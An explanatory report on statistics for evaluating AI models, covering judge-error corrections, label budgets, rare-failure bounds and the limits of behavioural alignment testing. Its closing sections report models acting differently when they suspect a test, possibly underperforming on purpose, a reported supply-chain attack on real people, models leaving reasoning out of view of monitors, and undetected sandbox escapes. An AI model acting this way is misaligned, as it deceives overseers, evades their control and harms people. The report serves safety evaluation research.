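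A version called PPI++ scales the judge's contribution to suit its quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the best scaling, PPI++ is as precise as AIPW in large samples when labels and verdicts are pass/fail. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proves that if the analyst uses an informative judge optimally, it can only reduce the variance. With few labels, though, the analyst may not know how to do that.

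Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested these methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46. A random 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, served as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and AIPW were 27 to 30 points wide on average, while the usual interval from the labels alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, so using these judges did not reduce the number of labels needed.

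### Choosing which answers to label

Answers don't all need the same chance of being labelled, as long as the evaluator sets each chance in advance and none is zero. Labels are most useful where the predictions are least certain. If the three judges err independently, 99% of the answers in row 111 and 72% of those in row 011 are correct. The best design would then give an answer in row 011 more than four times the chance of being labelled as one in row 111. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends this kind of allocation and shows how to calculate how many human ratings a study needs.

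Giving some cases a higher chance of being labelled than others may reduce variance only slightly. Ameur and colleagues simulated a design that uses a first wave of labels to estimate the best chances. With 20,000 cases, its variance was 7.6% above the lowest possible, compared with 7.7% when every case had an equal chance. With 500,000 cases, the design's variance was 1.8% above the lowest possible. Equal chances are a sensible default for most evaluators.

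### Random audits and reused corrections

In the four-agent simulation from the previous section, Ameur and colleagues also tested AIPW with random labelling, which they call a random audit. The table compares it with reusing the judge's old error rates.

| Method | Maximum bias | Average error | How often 95% intervals contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused correction | 24.5 points | 16.8 points | 1.6% |
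| AIPW, equal chances | under 0.3 points | 2.3 points | 93.9% |
| AIPW, chances based on uncertainty | under 0.3 points | 2.1 points | 95.0% |

The paper doesn't give the size of the audit in this benchmark. In its separate simulation with 48 groups, auditing 12% of the new agent's work gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points.

The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say that the method still needs testing on real agents with live judges. The benchmark's agents differ in ways that make the reused correction fail, so a typical bias could be much smaller than 24.5 points. The audit is unbiased regardless of these details because its sample is drawn at random.

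### When to estimate the judge's error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* instead uses the labels to estimate the two error rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction. In our sample, the estimated sensitivity is 226/248 = 0.911 and the specificity is 118/152 = 0.776, so θ is (0.62 + 0.776 − 1) / 0.687 = 0.576.

The margin of error has to include uncertainty from both sets of data. If n answers have verdicts, and the labelled sample contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers,

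variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀] / J²

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance, or 5.2 points here. Treating the two error rates as exact would leave only the first term and give a margin of 1.4 points. The resulting interval, 0.562 to 0.590, would exclude the true value of 0.6. With small samples, the paper also adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate.

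The correct margin of 5.2 points is wider than the 4.8 points from the labels alone. With unlimited verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction beats labels alone only if both rates exceed about 0.854. Even when both are 0.9, it wins only if θ is between 0.17 and 0.83. The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

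Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that even basic PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, if the judge is imperfect and has a positive J. An evaluator who has labels for a random sample of the answers being evaluated should therefore prefer AIPW or PPI++.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is better than PPI when the labels come from data with a different true pass rate. Suppose the labels come from the harder questions that judges 1 and 2 graded earlier, where θ was 0.3 and judge 1 passed 41%. PPI would subtract that 11-point excess from the new pass rate of 62% and estimate θ at 0.51, when it is really 0.6. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 0.6, because judge 1's error rates are the same on both sets. If they differed, the correction would have the transfer bias described in the previous section.

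### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels, adding unlimited verdicts is worth at most multiplying the number of labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). This factor is at most 2 under the following conditions:

- Labels and verdicts are pass/fail.
- The labelled answers are a uniform random sample.
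- The estimator is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The judge helps by identifying which answers are wrong. If it is no more accurate than the model, it makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The three judges below all agree with the labels 90% of the time, but they reduce the number of labels needed by different amounts.

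| Judge's mistakes | Labels are worth up to |
|---|---|
| Fails 100 correct answers | 1.8 times as many |
| Fails 50 correct answers and passes 50 incorrect ones | 1.25 times as many |
| Passes all 100 incorrect answers | No more |

A high agreement rate is therefore not enough to show that a judge will save labels.

A better judge can save more. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI is 2/ε. In our example, Judge 1 makes 35% as many mistakes as the model, so its limit is 5.7, but its actual factor is only 2.0. In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, pass/fail verdicts gave a factor above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models in these tests are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

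The most promising way round the limit is to choose tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it, because the judge can then be much more accurate than the model. Another is to divide the questions into groups and apply PPI to each, as Fisch, Maynez and colleagues do in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. Dorner and colleagues found that, for leading models, this rarely beat ordinary sampling within the same groups by more than a factor of two.

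The theorem also doesn't cover estimators that accept some bias, such as the one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. At best, that estimator reduces mean squared error by about 30%, as much as using about 1.4 times as many labels would.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adjusts the probability of comparing each pair of models as results arrive, and uses a judge's verdicts to reduce how often it must sample expensive or weak models.

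### Repeated looking and related tasks

A random sample can still give misleading intervals if the evaluator keeps checking the results and stops when they look decisive. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look, but the chance of at least one miss grows with repeated looks. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and checked each one after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The usual intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits.

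They recommend a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. If θ is 0.5, a gambler who bets against that value at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The evaluator can therefore rule out 0.5 if the stake grows that much, and can test every other value in the same way. In 99.5% of the simulated audits, every interval in the sequence contained the true value, although the final intervals were wider than the usual ones. The guarantee holds only if the model stays the same and the tasks are drawn independently.

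Labels on related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent labels. If 400 labels cover ten questions about each of 40 documents, and correctness has a correlation of 0.2 within a document, the labels are equivalent to only 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 143 independent ones, which raises the margin of error from 4.8 points to 8.0. In another of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, eight equally good systems attempted ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems 18.8% of the time. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

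### When experts disagree

All these methods assume that the expert labels are correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) finds that two methods of combining labels with verdicts did better on average than a few expert labels alone, but warns that experts make mistakes too. If experts mislabel 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, a θ of 0.6 will look like 0.59, however many answers they label.

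Sometimes there is no single correct label. When rating whether a comment is toxic, for example, a careful person may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such ratings in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, and call this condition rating indeterminacy in the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

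Most rating tasks make people choose one option, which hides whether they found other options reasonable too. Suppose half of the raters call a comment toxic. The raters may be split between those who firmly believe it is toxic and those who firmly believe it isn't, or they may all find both answers reasonable and choose at random. Both cases produce the same split, so collecting more forced choices won't distinguish them. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to select every option they consider reasonable. This separates the two cases, although raters can still make mistakes.

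Forced choices can also make a good judge look bad. If human raters answer "no" whenever both answers are reasonable and a judge answers "yes", their labels will often differ even though they agree on which answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The model chosen using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

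PPI and AIPW have the same weakness, because they estimate the average of whatever labels the experts give. Suppose that, for each of the 10,000 comments, 30% of raters would call it toxic. With one randomly chosen rater per comment, both methods would correctly estimate the average rating at 0.30, but the share of comments that most raters consider toxic is zero. Before collecting labels, evaluators therefore need to decide which of these quantities they want to estimate.

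If the experts can mark an answer as one that could reasonably be judged either correct or incorrect, the evaluator can report a range. For example, if a random sample of 400 answers has 208 that are correct, 132 that are incorrect and 60 that could be either, then 52% are clearly correct and 67% are at least arguably correct. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. Labelling more answers would shrink those margins, but the 15-point gap would remain.

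## Rare failures and behaviour that changes under test

Even if the experts agree on every label, a model that fails once in a million answers has a 99% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. The usual margin of error for a random sample would then be wrong, because it is zero when the estimate is 100%.

### The rule of three

A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a perfect record would still be reasonably likely.

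1. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n.
2. Set this chance to 5% and take logarithms. Then n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a model passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in n tests more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 passes, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate would make 300 mistakes in a day of a million answers. With one failure in the 10,000 tests, the bound would be about 4.7 in 10,000.

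The rule also gives the number of passes needed to support a claim. The last column below assumes that an expert takes one minute to label each answer.

| Claimed failure rate | Passes needed, with no failures | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| At most 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 50 million hours |

One person could do the work for the second claim in about three months, and the third would take 25,000 years of full-time work. An automatic check such as Freivalds' test would remove this labour, but most tasks have no such check.

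The rule assumes the tests are random draws from the uses that matter. Closely related tests provide less evidence than independent ones. The rule also assumes the model stays the same. If a developer changes the model after a failure, the earlier passes are evidence only about the old version.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier. A common target for the most critical systems on an airliner is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued for this reason that testing cannot establish such reliability for software.

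They also rejected the shortcut of testing several versions of a program separately and assuming that they fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and the whole system fails only when all three fail together. If the failures are independent, the system fails on 1 input in a billion, and a few thousand tests of each version seem to be enough. But if all three share a fault that affects 1 input in a million, the system fails a thousand times as often as claimed, and detecting that fault would take about 3 million tests. The shortcut therefore relies on a claim of independence that is as untestable as the original claim about reliability. The same problem arises when language-model judges share errors.

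Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, using Bayesian methods. Suppose an analyst initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the model passes n tests without a failure, the analyst should put the probability that it will also pass the next m uses at (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 10,000 passes, the probability of another 10,000 is therefore only about one half. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no feasible amount of testing can make someone extremely confident unless they were very confident before testing.

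Bayesians reply that people sometimes have good reasons to be confident before testing. For a small program, a mathematical proof and a careful design review might justify 90% confidence that it can never fail. Suppose we accept that figure and assume nothing about the failure rate if the program can fail. The table compares the two starting points after 10,000 passes.

| Belief before testing | Chance of no failure in the next 10,000 uses | Chance of no failure in the next million |
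|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 50% | 1% |
| 90% chance that failure is impossible | At least 97.4% | At least 90.5% |

Without the tests, both figures in the second row would be 90%. The tests add a lot of confidence about an amount of future use similar to the amount tested, but hardly any about a hundred times as much. Nearly all the confidence about that larger amount comes from the proof and the review.

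The reply is sound, but it requires evidence of that kind. Few people would give a large language model a 90% chance of never answering wrongly. Narrower claims are easier to support. For example, if the software around the model has no permission to delete files, an engineer can be very confident that the model won't delete one, however it behaves.

### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

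Failures that are rare in tests are more dangerous if they are more common in use. As an example of ordinary distribution shift, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes a self-driving car tested with very little snow but owned by someone in a snowy region. Srivastava proves how large the resulting error can be when the evaluator sees only the system's outputs.

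The proof compares a safe world, where the model never fails, with an unsafe world, where it gives the same answers except under one condition, in which it fails. Let m be the number of tests, ε the share of tests in which the condition occurs, and δ the share of real uses in which it occurs. Let L be the increase in the failure rate when the condition occurs, which is 1 if the model then always fails.

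1. The chance that all m tests miss the condition is (1 − ε)^m.
2. If they all miss it, the test record is the same in both worlds, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate in both.
3. The true failure rates in use are 0 in the safe world and δ × L in the unsafe one. No single estimate can be close to both.

From this, Srivastava derives a lower bound on the expected error in whichever world is worse for the evaluator:

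expected error ≥ (δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose a model is tested 10,000 times, and the condition has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each test but a 1 in 10 chance in each real use. There is then a 90.5% chance that none of the tests includes the condition. If L = 1, the bound is 0.1/4 × 0.905 = 0.0226, or about 2.3 percentage points.

The true minimum is about twice as high. Even for an evaluator who knows all of these numbers, the best strategy is to estimate a failure rate of 4.75% whenever no failures appear. That estimate is wrong by 4.75 points in the safe world. In the unsafe world, it is wrong by 5.25 points if the tests miss the condition, and the average error across tests that miss it and tests that catch it is again 4.75 points. No strategy does better in both worlds.

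After 10,000 passes, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03%. That bound is correct for inputs like the tests, but in the unsafe world the failure rate in use is 10%, more than 300 times the bound.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the tests are independent draws, that the evaluator has no data from real use, and that the two models behave identically whenever the condition is absent. If the unsafe model behaved even slightly differently then, the evaluator might notice. The bound is also a worst-case result, and the theorem doesn't estimate how likely the model is to be unsafe. Srivastava notes that the proofs use models constructed as worst cases, and that models from ordinary training may not behave like them.

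An evaluator with good reasons to think the unsafe world is unlikely can therefore expect a much smaller error. If the unsafe world has a 1% probability, an evaluator who estimates zero after a perfect record will be wrong by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. But the evaluator can't infer the 1% from that record, since a perfect record is likely in both worlds.

Data from real use would help more than extra tests of the same kind. Detecting the condition with 95% probability would take about 300,000 of the original tests, but only about 30 random cases from real use, where the condition occurs a tenth of the time. An evaluator who suspects that snow is the problem could also test the car in snow.

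That second option is an example of adaptive testing, in which the evaluator chooses each test in the light of earlier results. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testing is far weaker:

expected error ≥ (ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, ten thousand times smaller than before, because δ has dropped out of the formula. In the models this proof uses, the condition is on average just as rare in use as in the tests, so the theorem doesn't show that a skilled adaptive tester will miss failures that are common in use. To cover that case, Srivastava needs additional assumptions from cryptography, including limits on what the tester can compute. The paper leaves open whether stronger guarantees hold against adaptive testers.

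### Testing for alignment

Behaviour that depends on whether a model is being tested is the hardest kind to assess. Here, an aligned model is one that acts as its developers intend in every situation, including those nobody has tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can distinguish an aligned model from one that is not if models can respond to signs that they are being tested.

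Suppose model A is aligned, and model B behaves exactly like A when it detects a test and differently otherwise. If B detects every test, any given result is as likely from B as from A. Passing the tests therefore shows only that a model is one of those that would pass, which include both A and B.

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation, but less reliably when they only implied one. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such models. The definition of test awareness is also broad enough to cover any model whose behaviour varies with some feature that is more common in tests, so B could be a model that merely handles tidy, exam-like prompts better than messy real ones.

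In Srivastava's formula, a model that never misbehaves in tests has an ε of zero, so the factor (1 − ε)^m is 1 and more tests don't reduce the error. But this requires the model to recognise every test. Suppose B mistakes 1 test in 100 for real use and misbehaves in a tenth of those. It will fail 1 test in 1,000, and 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. How much more testing helps in practice therefore depends on how well a model can tell tests from real use.

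A natural objection is that this is ordinary underdetermination, since any finite set of observations fits many theories. A bridge that has carried 10,000 lorries might have a design that makes it collapse under the next one, but nobody worries about this because we know how steel behaves and have no reason to expect such a bridge. According to the objection, prior knowledge and an understanding of mechanisms can narrow the possibilities for AI models in the same way.

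Passing tests can make it more likely that a model is aligned without helping us tell an aligned model from one that behaves well only in tests. Suppose that before testing we think there is a 60% chance that a model is aligned, a 10% chance that it behaves well only in tests, and a 30% chance that it misbehaves openly. If it passes tests that an openly misbehaving model would certainly fail and the other two kinds would certainly pass, the chance that it is aligned rises to 86%, and the chance that it behaves well only in tests rises to 14%. The tests rule out open misbehaviour, but the first possibility is still six times as likely as the second. Passing more tests of this kind would not change that ratio, whatever it was at the start.

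The comparison with the bridge also fails in one respect, because steel cannot detect an inspector but some engineered systems can detect tests. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and more laboratory tests of the same kind could not have revealed it. For AI models, the strength of the objection therefore depends partly on whether they detect tests and behave differently as a result.

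### How often models suspect a test

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

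*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made.

| Model | Audit transcripts that scored 6 or more |
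|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The 43% and the 96% don't conflict, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without acting on that possibility. The 43% also comes from a judge, so judging errors can distort it, as with any other pass rate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both at least 0.8, the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 54%.

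Neither figure shows how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether test awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Even if awareness changed a choice in 43% of the transcripts, the audit's conclusions would barely change as long as the model would have behaved acceptably either way. They could change a great deal if it would have misbehaved in even a small part of those transcripts.

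Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

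Evaluators have reason not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought nothing was real, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. When a model suspects a test, a failure is more informative than a pass, because a model that behaves well only when watched would also pass.

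Newer models have behaved better, but it isn't clear why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether later models improved through better training or because they noticed the evaluation. The improved results fit both explanations. Repeating the tests with fewer signs that they are tests might help show which is right, if the model doesn't become suspicious anyway.

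### What supports a low-risk claim

Developers have to decide whether to use and release models despite this uncertainty. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Only the alignment tests rely directly on testing the models in question, so Anthropic is using the kind of prior evidence that the bridge objection calls for. Anthropic lists as one limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

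METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

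Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its checks.

An argument from limited capabilities avoids the problem of models A and B, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever it is inclined to do. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities in agreeing with Anthropic's low-risk claim. But the argument assumes that tests reveal everything a model can do, and a model that recognises a test might perform below its ability. The argument also stops working once models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

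Evaluators must also know which capabilities a catastrophe would require. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary combination of stealth and awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither case involved concealment, so even a correct finding that a model lacks stealth would not show that it can't do severe damage.

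### Evidence from inside and around the model

Evidence about how a model works can distinguish A from B even when their test results are identical. One source is a probe, a tool that detects whether the model is in a certain internal state, such as the belief that it is being tested. Like any other judge, a probe has a sensitivity and a specificity, and Srivastava's formula for how often a dangerous state occurs in use is the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

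Researchers can measure the probe's error rates on models trained to have a known hidden behaviour, but they must then assume that the rates also apply to models in which the behaviour arose by accident.

Srivastava also tries to use a probe to estimate the overall failure rate in use, but makes a mistake. The paper correctly adjusts its estimate of how often the dangerous state occurs, but its correction for how often the model fails in each state leaves out how common the states are. Suppose the probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the dangerous state occurs in 10% of uses, and the model fails in those uses and no others. The true failure rate is 10%, but the paper's formulas would give 1.2%, even with unlimited data.

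Another source of evidence is the reasoning that models write before they answer. If a model had to write down any plan to misbehave, finding no such plan would be strong evidence that it had none. It is becoming less safe to assume that models must do this. 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

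Training records can make some explanations of a model's good test results more likely than others. For example, if a developer rewarded a model for passing tests that it could recognise, it becomes more plausible that the model is misaligned and behaves well only when it detects a test. But anyone who uses such records to argue that this is unlikely must assume that they know which kinds of training produce misalignment.

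Developers can also limit the damage a model could do by restricting its access and monitoring its actions in use. They don't need to know whether the model is A or B, but the restrictions and monitors have to work. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated restricted environments (sandboxes) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A developer who relies on monitoring should measure how often it works against each new model, including when the model is trying to avoid detection.
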